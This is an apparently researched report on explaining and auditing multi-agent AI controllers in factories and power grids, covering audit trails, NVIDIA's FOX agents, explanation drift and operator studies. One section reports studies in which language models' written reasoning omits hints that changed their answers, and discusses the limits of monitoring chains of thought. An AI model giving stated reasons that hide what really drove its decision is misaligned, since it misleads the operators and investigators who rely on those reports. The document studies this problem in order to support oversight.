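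Causal contribution is how much the outcome depended on what an agent did. Fault also requires that the agent, or a person, failed to meet a standard. Suppose the compressor plant has a rule that A must not raise its output once B has claimed a shortage. If A raises it anyway, a Shapley calculation with idle substitutes still assigns each agent 1.5 units of the surplus, though only A broke the rule. Without that rule, neither agent did anything wrong by the plant's own standards, and the fault more plausibly lies with the engineers who connected two agents to one tank without deciding which should respond. The Shapley calculation can't show this because it doesn't include the engineers as players.

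Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face a penalty. It falls on people and companies, and depends on the applicable law, the contracts, and what each party knew and did. Evidence of causation can matter legally before anyone has established fault, as it does for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

Contribution scores would be a poor basis for dividing the costs between two suppliers, because different substitute controllers give different scores, all correctly calculated. A's supplier could insist on the old controllers as substitutes, which attributes the whole surplus to B, while B's supplier could insist on idle ones, which splits it equally. Companies that want to use such scores in a dispute should agree on the substitutes, the outcome measure and the simulator before an incident, when neither side knows which choice will favour it.

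## Records and stated reasons of language-model agents

Engineers usually have to rerun the process to find out what a learned controller contributed to an outcome. Language-model agents leave much more to read, including their messages, records of the software they called and often a written reason for each step. Whether this material explains a decision depends on what the plant kept and on whether the written reasons are true.

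### How a team of agents handles a defect

In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA (2026) described how a team of agents could investigate a fault on a line that mounts components on circuit boards. The system, the Factory Operations Blueprint (FOX), is a reference design that manufacturers adapt to their own plants. This is the vendor's account, and the details of the agents come from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page.

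The example starts when the line's automatic camera inspection flags a board. A second inspection follows, a robot takes the board to rework, and an investigation of the cause ends with a PDF report.

| Agent | What it works with | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory manager | The task, a memory of earlier work and the access policies | Interprets the task and coordinates the other agents |
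| Visual inspection | NVIDIA's Cosmos model, which interprets images | The second inspection |
| Fleet management | Transport robots, which NVIDIA demonstrated in a simulator | Transport to rework |
| Root cause analysis | Readings over time and an anomaly-detection tool | The report, with evidence and a recommended correction |

Developers using FOX define which decisions an operator must review. One factory could require approval before a robot moves a board, and another only before anyone changes the line's settings. At the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, agents built with FOX run simulations for rush orders. A person there decides on the production plan in dialogue with AI agents, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen* (2026).

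A separate NVIDIA design for an agent that analyses industrial alarms has a more definite approval rule. The agent receives one alarm with its sensor readings and looks up the history, the repair instructions and similar past cases. Within seconds, it returns an observation, a probable cause, a remedy and a recommended action. If its confidence is high and the action is within policy, the software marks the action for automatic dispatch. Otherwise, a technician gets the case with the evidence attached.

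People can also control what the agents are allowed to do. In FOX, the OpenShell software enforces access policies by checking each action against them. According to NVIDIA, an agent that runs into a limit can propose a policy change, but a person has final approval.

NVIDIA announced FOX in June 2026 and named four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy it. One of them, Foxconn, is connecting hundreds of specialised agents and projects an 80% improvement in the time it takes to find root causes. A faster investigation can still reach the wrong cause.

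### What an audit trail has to contain

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of inputs, messages, decisions and actions, kept for later examination. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the trail should reveal tampering and link technical events to the people who approved them or granted exceptions. EU law sets minimum retention periods for some systems' records but leaves most of their content to the provider, so a plant has to decide what to record.

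Software can log agents at several points, and one kind of log doesn't replace another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording each call to a model or tool from recording the messages and handovers between agents. For example, if one agent tells another about a high temperature, an investigator needs the call records to see which sensor it queried and the message records to see how it reported the result.

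The table draws mainly on *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes eight fields for every event, and on *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The row on sensors adapts their general advice about inputs for use in a plant.

| Field | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A separate identifier for each agent, its role, and who delegated the task to it | Nobody can tell which agent issued an order |
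| Versions | Model, tools, instructions and access policy | Engineers can't tell which version made the decision |
| Sensor snapshot | The values the agent received, when the sensor measured them and when the agent asked | An old reading looks current |
| Documents and memory | The tickets, manuals and notes the agent retrieved | A misleading document stays hidden |
| Messages | Full text, sender, recipient and time | Nobody can find where a detail got lost |
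| Tool calls | The request, the response, any error and any change made before the error | A half-finished change looks like no change |
| Policy checks | Each permission, refusal or escalation, and the rule behind it | Investigators can't see what the agents tried to do |
| Approval | Who approved what, when, and what the screen showed | The approver gets blamed for information that never appeared |

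*Agent Flight Recorder* identifies retrieved sources by a hash, a short code computed from the content. A hash can show that a document has changed, but it can't restore the original. Many historians, the databases that store sensor readings, thin out old data to save space. If a plant stores only a reference to the historian, the exact values may be gone a year later.

Each log entry also has to cover a step small enough to show where an error began. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that one entry for a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a check is too coarse for this. It also recommends recording the version of the log format, because renaming an event can make old and new failures impossible to compare.

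Approvals are easy to record badly because work can change after someone approves it. Suppose a technician approves an inspection of two bearings but the replacement of only one, and a planning agent then splits the work into separate jobs. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the latest decision, including its limits, attached to the work through every change. It also recommends keeping evidence of completion that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. In a plant, this evidence could be a vibration reading taken after the repair.

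Logs should also record refusals. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a supervising agent that accepts or declines every proposal from the agents below it. Each decision has one entry in a log that nobody can edit, and the entry for a refusal names the rule that the proposal would have broken. An operator could use such a log to find out exactly which agent refrained from acting, but only for decisions that pass through the supervisor.

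### Recording the decision itself

An audit trail often contains hundreds of events around a decision. A structured decision record condenses them into one form with the agent's choice, the alternatives it considered, its confidence and the evidence it used.

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a short plan with the rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, the tool calls with their errors, the safety rules that the decision triggered, and timestamped signatures. Before the system releases a decision, software checks that the signatures and hashes are valid and that the plan matches the recorded actions closely enough. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and reverses the decision. Packets from several agents can be linked to show what each agent passed to the others.

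Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet in a deployed system or with users, and it would need changes for use in a plant. Their example has fields for differences between demographic groups and for carbon emissions, but none for the age of a sensor reading or for confidence. Reversing a decision is also harder in a plant, because an order cannot be cancelled once a mechanic has carried it out.

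An agent's stated confidence is useful only if someone has checked it against results. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 200 diagnoses, about 180 should be right. If only 120 are, an automatic-dispatch rule with a 90% threshold will send out two wrong orders for every three right ones. A maintenance department can check this against its closed tickets.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping rejected alternatives "when the system represented them". If a program scored three possible faults and picked the one with the highest score, the scores are part of how it decided. But a list of rejected options that a language model wrote after reaching its answer is only more text from the same model, and it might describe a comparison that never took place.

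### How often the stated reason is the real one

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhu and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured the size of this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the team checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

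Another 2025 experiment produced much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two reversed. Some models answered yes both times and gave an argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%.

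The experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured different things, so their results do not conflict. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions that arise without any deliberately added influence, while Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a known influence. The second test is closer to conditions in an industrial plant, where an agent's input contains many potential hints, such as an old ticket, an operator's guess or another agent's conclusion. Still, both experiments used short questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so neither percentage should be applied to a current agent in a factory.

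Developers consider models' written reasoning useful but insufficient. Chen, Benton and colleagues concluded that monitoring it is a promising way to notice bad behaviour but can't rule such behaviour out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning is more informative for some hard tasks because models have to write it out to complete them. They also warn that changes in training could remove this advantage. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes chains of thought from the audit trail, partly because they vary between providers and versions, and because a provider's contract may forbid logging them.

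An experienced reader may not catch a false reason. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which domain experts based their trust on how well an explanation matched what they already knew. A technician who has replaced many worn bearings may therefore accept "worn bearing" as the agent's reason too easily. It is safer to treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input it names and running the agent again.

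### A wrong order, traced through three agents

In an invented example, three language-model agents look after maintenance in the compressor plant.

- **Monitoring agent.** At 14:05 compressor B's temperature alarm sounds. The agent asks the historian for temperature and vibration. The temperature is current, but the vibration sensor lost its connection in the morning, so the historian returns a value from 08:10, when the compressor had just started and was shaking more than usual. The agent writes, "Temperature and vibration high on compressor B."
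- **Diagnosis agent.** It finds a ticket from March in which a new bearing cured the same alarm. It reports a worn bearing with 90% confidence and rejects a clogged cooler because that "would not raise vibration".
- **Planning agent.** It drafts an order for a new bearing, which the technician on shift approves at 14:20.

The next morning a mechanic finds a sound bearing and a cooler full of dust.

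The audit trail records the times of the vibration measurement and the request, so an investigator can see that the reading was almost six hours old when the request was made. The message to the diagnosis agent left out the measurement time. The approval entry shows that the technician saw the diagnosis but not the age of the reading.

According to the decision record, the diagnosis agent considered the cooler and rejected it because of the vibration. Its stated reason is that high temperature and high vibration together indicate a worn bearing. All the evidence now seems to point to the old reading, so the investigator could have the sensor reconnected and close the case.

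But the same model wrote both the stated reason and the grounds for rejecting the cooler, so their agreement proves little. To test them, the investigator runs the diagnosis agent 20 times with each combination of inputs:

| Vibration reading | March ticket | Runs that blamed the bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Old, high | Included | 19 of 20 |
| Current, normal | Included | 15 of 20 |
| Old, high | Removed | 4 of 20 |
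| Current, normal | Removed | 1 of 20 |

The ticket influenced the diagnosis much more than the vibration did, although the agent never gave the ticket as a reason. The agent would still have blamed the bearing three times out of four if the sensor had been reconnected.

The reruns are possible only because the plant kept the exact inputs and still has the same version of the model. A provider can withdraw a model it hosts, so a plant that wants to be able to rerun old decisions has a good reason to use models it can store itself, such as the open models that NVIDIA offers for FOX.

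### Why explanations of the steps don't add up

Each agent's step in this example has a reasonable explanation. The monitoring agent reported what the historian returned, the diagnosis agent found a matching case, and the planning agent followed the diagnosis. None of these explanations shows the investigator why the plant ordered a bearing it didn't need.

Zhu and colleagues made this argument in general terms in January 2026. Besides the delays and incompatible forms of explanation described earlier, they cite the problem of systems that handle many requests at once. If the three agents were working on five alarms, their entries would be mixed together, and a note stored during one investigation could influence another. A case number on every entry would separate most of them, but an investigator would also need to know which notes each agent had read.

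They also object to using Shapley values for such systems, because the components depend on one another. The diagnosis depends on the monitoring agent, and there is no order without a diagnosis. If all three agents are needed to produce an order, each gets a third of the credit or blame, whatever it did. This is a sound objection to removing whole agents, but it doesn't apply to changing one input at a time, as in the reruns.

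The most practical remedy Zhu and colleagues propose is to build system-level analysis into the platforms that run agents, so that companies don't each have to write their own. Shared tools could collect the records, separate simultaneous cases and prepare reruns. They also propose automatic analysis of causes over time. This is much harder, and current methods for finding the faulty step in a log are unreliable.

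One proposal is for developers to test new tools on artificial cases with failures built in. The developers then know the cause of each failure, but Xu and Gao found that inserted errors can leave clues that natural ones don't. Tests should therefore include real failures too, even though experts have to work out their causes by hand.

Zhu and colleagues also propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent the model. Usefulness is worth measuring, but it is a poor substitute for fidelity. The explanation based on vibration would usefully have led the plant to repair a disconnected sensor, but the agent would have kept ordering bearings.

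Finally, they call for transparency rules that cover sequences of decisions and coordination between agents. Such rules could require suppliers to share the records an investigator needs to follow a case from one company's agent to another's, but would not make the agents' stated reasons more accurate.

### What complete logs leave out

Even a complete log of the bearing order contains no entry with the real reason for it. The investigator had to suspect the March ticket first, and then needed 80 reruns to find its influence. The ticket was misleading because the technician had also cleaned the cooler and hadn't written it down, so no record of the agents could include the cleaning.

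Reading the logs also takes time. NVIDIA's article on alarms mentions plants with hundreds of alarms an hour. If agents analyse 200 alarms an hour and get 1% wrong, they make 16 errors in an eight-hour shift. The Who&When experts needed 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, one person would take more than seven hours to explain the 16 errors, and would first have to find them among the shift's 1,600 analyses.

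## Keeping explanations valid as the plant changes

The investigator in the bearing case could test the agent's stated reason because the plant still had the same version of the model. An explanation of a past decision stays correct for the version that made the decision, so engineers should store the two together. Other explanations describe what the agents generally do, such as a list of rules on an operator's screen or a stored what-if answer. These can become wrong while operators are still using them, as in the compressor plant:

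| Change | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment wears | Compressor B adds 2 units of air instead of 3 | "B's response restores the balance" is no longer true, although B's policy is the same |
| The factory makes a new product | Machines draw air in short bursts | The agents face situations that the rules barely cover |
| A technician replaces a sensor | The new sensor reads 0.1 bar too high | "B responds below 7.8 bar" still fits the reading, but not the real pressure |
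| Engineers retrain agent B | B responds sooner to shortages | B's rules are out of date, and A's actions have different results |

Retraining a model can make its explanations outdated even if the data hardly change. *ReasonX* (2026) compares two decision trees trained with the same settings on two halves of the same income dataset. Some statements about what would have changed the first tree's prediction did not fully hold for the second.

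The share of stored counterfactuals that stay valid as a model changes varies widely. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) used a method designed to withstand model changes, and stored the counterfactuals it produced while a model kept learning from artificial data that gradually changed. At the end, only 29% to 35% of the counterfactuals in one data stream still led to the intended prediction, depending on the model, compared with at least 99% in another.

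*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how much less accurate feature attributions become after a model is retrained, using a model that flags unusual payments. The test replaced the five highest-ranked inputs with typical values and recorded how far the model's score moved. Replacing the old model's top five inputs moved the retrained model's score only 72% to 77% as far as replacing the top five from a fresh ranking. Replacing randomly chosen inputs moved it far less, so the old rankings were still informative. The loss didn't grow over the four periods tested, but the study covered only one fraud dataset and one type of model.

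### Detecting the change

Engineers know when they retrain an agent, replace a sensor or start making a new product, so the work order can trigger a check of the explanations. No work order records wear, so software has to look for it in the data.

A common method compares the recent values of each reading with those from training. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

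D = max | F_old(x) − F_new(x) |

Here F(x) is the share of values at or below x. In Ozechi's data, between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed significantly in each period. With about 59,000 records per period, even small changes are statistically significant, so if a plant raised an alarm for each one, its operators would soon ignore them. The plant also needs a threshold for the size of the change.

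*FMMO* (2026) combines drift detection with the model's estimated accuracy and the stability of its explanations, to notice drift before it shows up in accuracy. But stable explanations are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In the fraud study, the unchanged model's ranking of inputs stayed similar from one period to the next, while the effect of replacing the top five inputs fell by 9%. Part of that fall may only mean that the model's decisions depended on more inputs. The model's accuracy also fell, so the study doesn't show explanations failing while accuracy stays steady.

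Engineers also need to know what has changed. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to capture the drift and then applies ordinary explanation methods to it. For example, a plant could train a classifier to tell last month's readings from this month's. If the classifier relies mostly on compressor B's temperature, a technician knows where to look first.

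### Testing a joint summary

The most direct test compares the explanation with what the agents do. Suppose operators in the compressor plant have a summary with one list of rules for each agent. It counts as correct for a joint decision only if both agents act as their rules predict, and the plant requires this for at least 90 of the last 100 decisions. Engineers then retrain B:

| | A's rules correct | B's rules correct | Both correct |
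|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| After retraining | 91 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

Each list still passes on its own, but the joint summary fails. A's rules were wrong in 9 decisions and B's in 10, with no overlap, so the summary was wrong in 19. If B's rules had also been wrong in all 9 of the decisions A's got wrong, the summary would have been wrong in only 10. If five agents' rules were each correct 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the joint summary would be correct only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

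A's rules became less accurate, although nobody changed A, because B's new behaviour produces pressures that were rare when engineers fitted the rules. Engineers who retrain one agent therefore have to retest the explanations of every agent that shares its process.

The drop to 81 is unlikely to be chance. If the summary were correct 90% of the time, a result of 81 or lower would occur about once in 200 tests. This assumes the decisions are independent, but decisions made during the same disturbance tend to be similar, so the sample should cover many separate events.

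Engineers should also restart the count at each retraining. Otherwise, if the 100 decisions include 20 from the new version and 80 from the old one, the expected average is still 93, and it would not fall below 90 until the new version had made more than 40 of the 100 decisions.

Agreement on actions also says nothing about reasons, so engineers should repeat the separate test of stated reasons from the sample requirement.

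### Withdrawing and recomputing

Once the summary fails, the operator's screen should stop showing it and give the reason, such as "Summary withdrawn: agent B updated at 06:00." Ozechi recommends new explanations after every model update, but considers old ones useful as a secondary source until the new ones are ready. That makes sense for an engineer with time to check them, but an operator can't tell during a disturbance which parts are still valid.

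Some explanations can be repaired when the model is updated. Kostrzewa and colleagues retire a stored counterfactual if the updated model already gives the desired answer for the original case. They repair it if the model no longer gives that answer for the counterfactual, or gives it with less than 60% confidence. Each repair moves the counterfactual a small step towards recent cases with the desired answer, while also pulling it back towards the original case. On average, 95% to 100% of the repaired counterfactuals were valid at the end. But some were about twice as far from the original case as those from a simple new search, so an operator might be advised to make a larger change than necessary.

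Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, update feature attributions with every new observation:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × Δ

Δ is the drop in the current model's error on the latest observation when the reading is added to a random set of other readings. α sets how fast older observations lose weight. With α = 0.01, the score from before a change keeps 37% of its weight after 100 observations and 5% after 300. A larger α makes the scores respond faster to changes but also fluctuate more.

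An alternative is to recalculate the scores over a window of recent observations. Just after a change, this method tests the new model on old data. In artificial streams that changed often, recalculating over a window of 500 observations gave a mean squared error of 0.248, compared with 0.034 for iSAGE with the same number of model evaluations. In some cases, though, the window method reached the correct scores sooner.

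Muschalik and colleagues also simulated a water network with faulty pressure sensors. They trained a neural network to reproduce the sensor readings and used iSAGE to divide its error among the sensors, which made the faulty one easy to identify. iSAGE needs a correct answer to measure the error against. This is available for forecasts and sensor readings, but usually not for a controller's actions, so the method suits a plant's forecasting and fault-detection models better than its control policies.

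### Telling operators what changed

Operators who knew the old behaviour mainly need to know what is different. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a way to compare two policies that engineers could use for an old and a retrained version:

1. Run the old policy in a simulator and check at each step what the new one would do.
2. Where the actions differ, let the new policy take over for a few steps and record where it leads.
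3. Return to the point of disagreement and continue with the old policy.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed, because each policy leads to different situations.
5. Rank the disagreements by the difference in value between the two end states, and show the top few.

In an experiment with 74 people, those who saw these comparisons were significantly better at picking the stronger of two game-playing agents than those who saw a separate summary of each. In a second experiment, 45 people answered questions about the driving styles of simulated cars, and the advantage was significant for only one of two pairs. The participants, recruited online, compared single agents with different training, not successive versions of one agent.

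The ranking uses the agents' own estimates of value. If both versions of B underestimate the harm of a surplus, the most important disagreement could end up at the bottom of the ranking. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) records the states that two policies reach after they disagree, and a plant could instead rank disagreements by the difference in pressure between those states. Agent A should run in the simulation of each policy, since its reactions also change.

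Other methods describe the difference between two versions of a model in words or examples. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) fits rules to the cases in which the versions give different predictions. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) compares both versions' counterfactuals for the same cases. An engineer could use such results to write a short notice for the next shift: "B now raises its output at 7.9 bar instead of 7.7. Expect B to respond before A."

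### Systems that explain themselves

Ideally, software would notice when an explanation is needed and provide it without waiting for an engineer. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed research on this idea in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*. They found 507 publications and kept 105. Of these, 24 met their definition of self-explainability, which is the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. They excluded methods that only rank inputs, such as SHAP.

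The scale runs from level 0, no explanation, to level 5, where a system can explain all its past, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience. At level 1, an explanation is available, but the system doesn't decide when to give it. At level 2, the system recognises which behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Of the 24 approaches, eight were at level 1, only five had been implemented at level 2, and none went higher. The other eleven were concepts or theories. One of the level 2 systems identifies bottlenecks on an aircraft assembly line and writes a report with recommendations.

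Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating the systems, and they don't count how many have been evaluated. They also found that none of the work on self-explaining systems had measured robustness, which includes whether explanations remain stable under small changes. There is therefore little evidence on whether these systems would detect that their own explanations had gone out of date.

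### Explaining in time

An explanation can also be outdated because it arrives late. *In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues, proposes treating each explanation as a task with a deadline. Missing a soft deadline makes the system less useful, while missing a hard one counts as a failure and may have severe consequences. An agent would estimate how long an explanation will take and reduce the detail to fit the time available, but would always give at least a basic reason.

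The paper compares two designs. One puts control and reasoning in separate layers, which is easier to build but can't guarantee when an explanation will arrive. The paper favors the other because it schedules explanations alongside the control tasks. A plant using this second design would need proof that an explanation can never delay a valve movement. The proposal is a research plan, not a working system, and it assumes agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

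A controller that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 6,000 decisions a minute. No operator could read an explanation of each decision, and there would rarely be time to calculate one, since a single SHAP explanation can take thousands of model evaluations. The control loop should therefore only save a record, which another computer can use to explain a whole episode. The Darmstadt heating agent, which acts every three minutes, would have time to announce its next action.

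| When | For whom | What to provide | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each control cycle (milliseconds) | Software and investigators | Readings, action, time and policy version | Continue control and mark the gap in the record |
| Before a planned action (minutes) | Operator | The action, its main reason and the other agents' expected reactions | Postpone the action if that is safe |
| During a disturbance (seconds) | Operator | Who acted, by how much, and the main reason if known | Show the actions first and add the reason later |
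| Afterwards (hours or days) | Engineers and investigators | Attributions, reruns and a complete sequence of events | Extend the investigation |

An explanation that takes 30 seconds to calculate has to use the readings saved at the moment of the decision, because with current readings it would explain what the agent would do now. The screen should also show the time of the decision, since the agents may have acted again after it.

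### What a simulated plant can add

With a simulator, engineers can prepare a new explanation before the retrained agent enters service. They can run the new version of B with A, create shortages that are rare in the real plant, fit a new summary and test it. If the summary fails the test, they can delay the update.

One approach in the review by Beyer and colleagues uses a digital twin, a simulation linked to the real system, to explain the system's behaviour. This approach is still largely conceptual.

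The simulator can become outdated too. Suppose only B responds to the usual shortage of 3 units a minute. In a simulator built when B was new, B adds 3 units a minute and the pressure stays steady. The worn compressor adds only 2, so the real tank loses 1 unit a minute. After three minutes, the real pressure in the earlier example's 60-unit tank is about 5% lower than the simulated pressure. An operator might then read that B's response was enough and blame A for the falling pressure, when the cause is wear.

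Before using a simulator to answer a what-if question, engineers should replay the actual event and compare the simulated pressure with the recorded pressure. If the two differ by more than the effect they want to explain, the simulator is too inaccurate to answer the question. Even if they match closely, the simulator may be wrong about the alternative action, which may lead to conditions that the plant has never recorded. Alzetta and colleagues similarly say that simulation is a safer and cheaper way to test, but that a trial on real equipment gives stronger evidence. A short supervised test in which compressor B responds alone would show how much air it still adds.

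## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation that is current, accurate and on time may still not change what the operator does. Most studies of explanations in control rooms can't rule this out, because researchers asked operators whether the explanations were helpful but didn't measure how operators used them.

### Four measures

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others:

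- **Fidelity** concerns only the explanation and the agent, so engineers can test it without any operators.
- **Understanding** is whether a person can correctly state what the agents did, or predict what they will do next.
- **Decision quality** is whether the person then chooses a better action, or chooses it sooner.
- **Appropriate reliance** is whether the person follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

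*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, defines overreliance as accepting an AI's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the AI when that is inappropriate. To detect it, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) therefore logged people's decisions before and after they saw the AI's interface. Researchers can then count how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept a correct judgement when the advice was wrong.

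In an invented example, an operator faces 100 disturbances and must intervene or wait each time. The operator's first judgement is right in 75 cases and the AI's advice is right in 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the advice in 20, only the operator in 15, and neither in 5.

| | Correct decisions | Switched to correct advice | Kept own correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 75 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
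| Always follows the advice | 80 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 15 |
| Sees a persuasive explanation | 82 of 100 | 19 of 20 | 3 of 15 |
| Sees an informative explanation | 88 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 75 to 82, but it also makes the operator abandon 12 of 15 correct judgements. Measuring only decision quality would show the improvement but not this over-reliance. If the AI became less accurate, for example after a sensor fault, an operator who relied on it this much would make many more mistakes.

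Learned controllers often act without first advising the operator. Operators rely on such an agent by leaving it switched on, so the researcher has to count how often they leave a sound agent running and how often they stop a faulty one. With two agents, an operator can also stop the wrong one.

### What plant operators have tested

The German power-plant study mentioned earlier took place at Boxberg. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a neural network trained to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When it reproduces current readings badly, a dashboard reports an anomaly. A ring chart shows how much each sensor contributed to the total error. Operators can also see similar past anomalies, related alarms, and a sensor's actual trend beside the expected trend calculated by the network.

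In September 2023 the team presented the dashboard to operators at their training centre and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each part from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). All five gave the ring chart, the dashboard's version of feature importance, the highest rating. They also valued seeing which alarms belonged to an anomaly because they said it would save searching time.

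Dix and colleagues designed the explanations to help operators judge whether an anomaly was real or a false alarm. The dashboard's developers conducted the interviews and asked only for opinions. Dix and colleagues could have tested whether the explanations helped by showing the operators a mixture of real anomalies and false alarms, with and without the explanations, and counting correct judgements. The dashboard ran on exported data from one detection model, with no other agents.

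The ring chart also shows how an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead an operator. The chart adds up the same errors that produce the anomaly score, so it should be accurate about the model. But a blocked mill could disturb a sensor further along the process more than the mill's own sensor, and a field operator who followed the chart would then start looking in the wrong place.

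Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure understanding directly in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*. They covered the model's forecast with a piece of paper and asked each of 14 control-room operators from mining and pulp production to predict it from the explanations. These were apparently the same sessions in which operators misread the ranking of sensors.

Only two of seven operators in one process and two of six in the other used the explanations to do this. (These counts add up to 13 operators, not 14.) The rest looked at the sensors they normally watch and predicted where the process was heading. All eight mining operators had trouble finding what they needed because the dashboard left out sensors they usually check.

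An operator who predicts the process well may match the model's forecast without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. When the model is wrong, only an operator who understands it will predict its mistake. The paper describes how operators made their predictions but doesn't report how accurate the predictions were.

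### Results so far from AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is a European research project (October 2023 to March 2027) on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its main published evidence on operators comes from GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT. GridOptions forecasts line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes switching actions to prevent them.

The GridOptions tool shows operators evidence for and against several options, rather than giving them one recommendation to accept or reject. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), this reduces both overreliance and excessive distrust. The tool's evaluation didn't test that claim.

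*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help, and nobody failed a task. Three of the eight then did freer tasks and rated their workload and the tool's usability.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Average | Operators |
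|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Task success here means finding the right screens and options, so it doesn't show whether operators chose better ways to relieve the grid. Two of the three operators who rated workload were selected because they had done especially well in the first round. The study also didn't compare operators using the tool with operators working without it. Viebahn and colleagues note that a more stressful situation might produce different results and that the AI never gave a poor solution during the test. The study therefore contains no evidence on overreliance.

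Other parts of the project involve several learning agents. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Commission's CORDIS website covering the year to September 2025, describes distributed reinforcement learning for grids and railways, and agents that negotiate under human supervision. The project has also defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring workload and trust, but the report contains no results on human performance. Bessa, the project's coordinator, wrote in *AINETUS* in early 2026 that the project planned to integrate its software components that April, so experiments with operators may still follow.

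Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) observed operators at TenneT in two sessions for *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. They concluded that operators need a single plan quickly when a power line fails, but want to compare several plans when they prepare for the next day. An explanation that helps with planning may therefore be useless during a disturbance. The paper proposes a new design but doesn't measure its effect.

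### When an explanation didn't help

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared giving explanations with giving none. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents have explicit goals and plans. Such an agent can answer "Why did you do X?" by listing every relevant goal, belief and preference. For the contrastive question "Why did you do X instead of Y?", it can leave out whatever would apply equally to Y. For example, an agent that fetches coffee needs six items to explain why it took its own staff card, but only two to explain why it took that card instead of a colleague's.

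Winikoff recruited participants online and assigned them to receive full, contrastive or no explanations. They read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. He excluded people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently, which left 104 of the 161 responses.

Contrastive explanations led to significantly higher trust than full ones, but neither kind led to significantly higher trust than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none.

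Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He also describes the systems as trustworthy, so the loss of confidence was a disadvantage. If the robot had been making mistakes, the same loss would have been an improvement. A study therefore can't use trust ratings to judge whether an explanation is good unless it includes both sound and faulty behaviour. The participants weren't plant operators, they only answered questions, and each scenario involved one agent.

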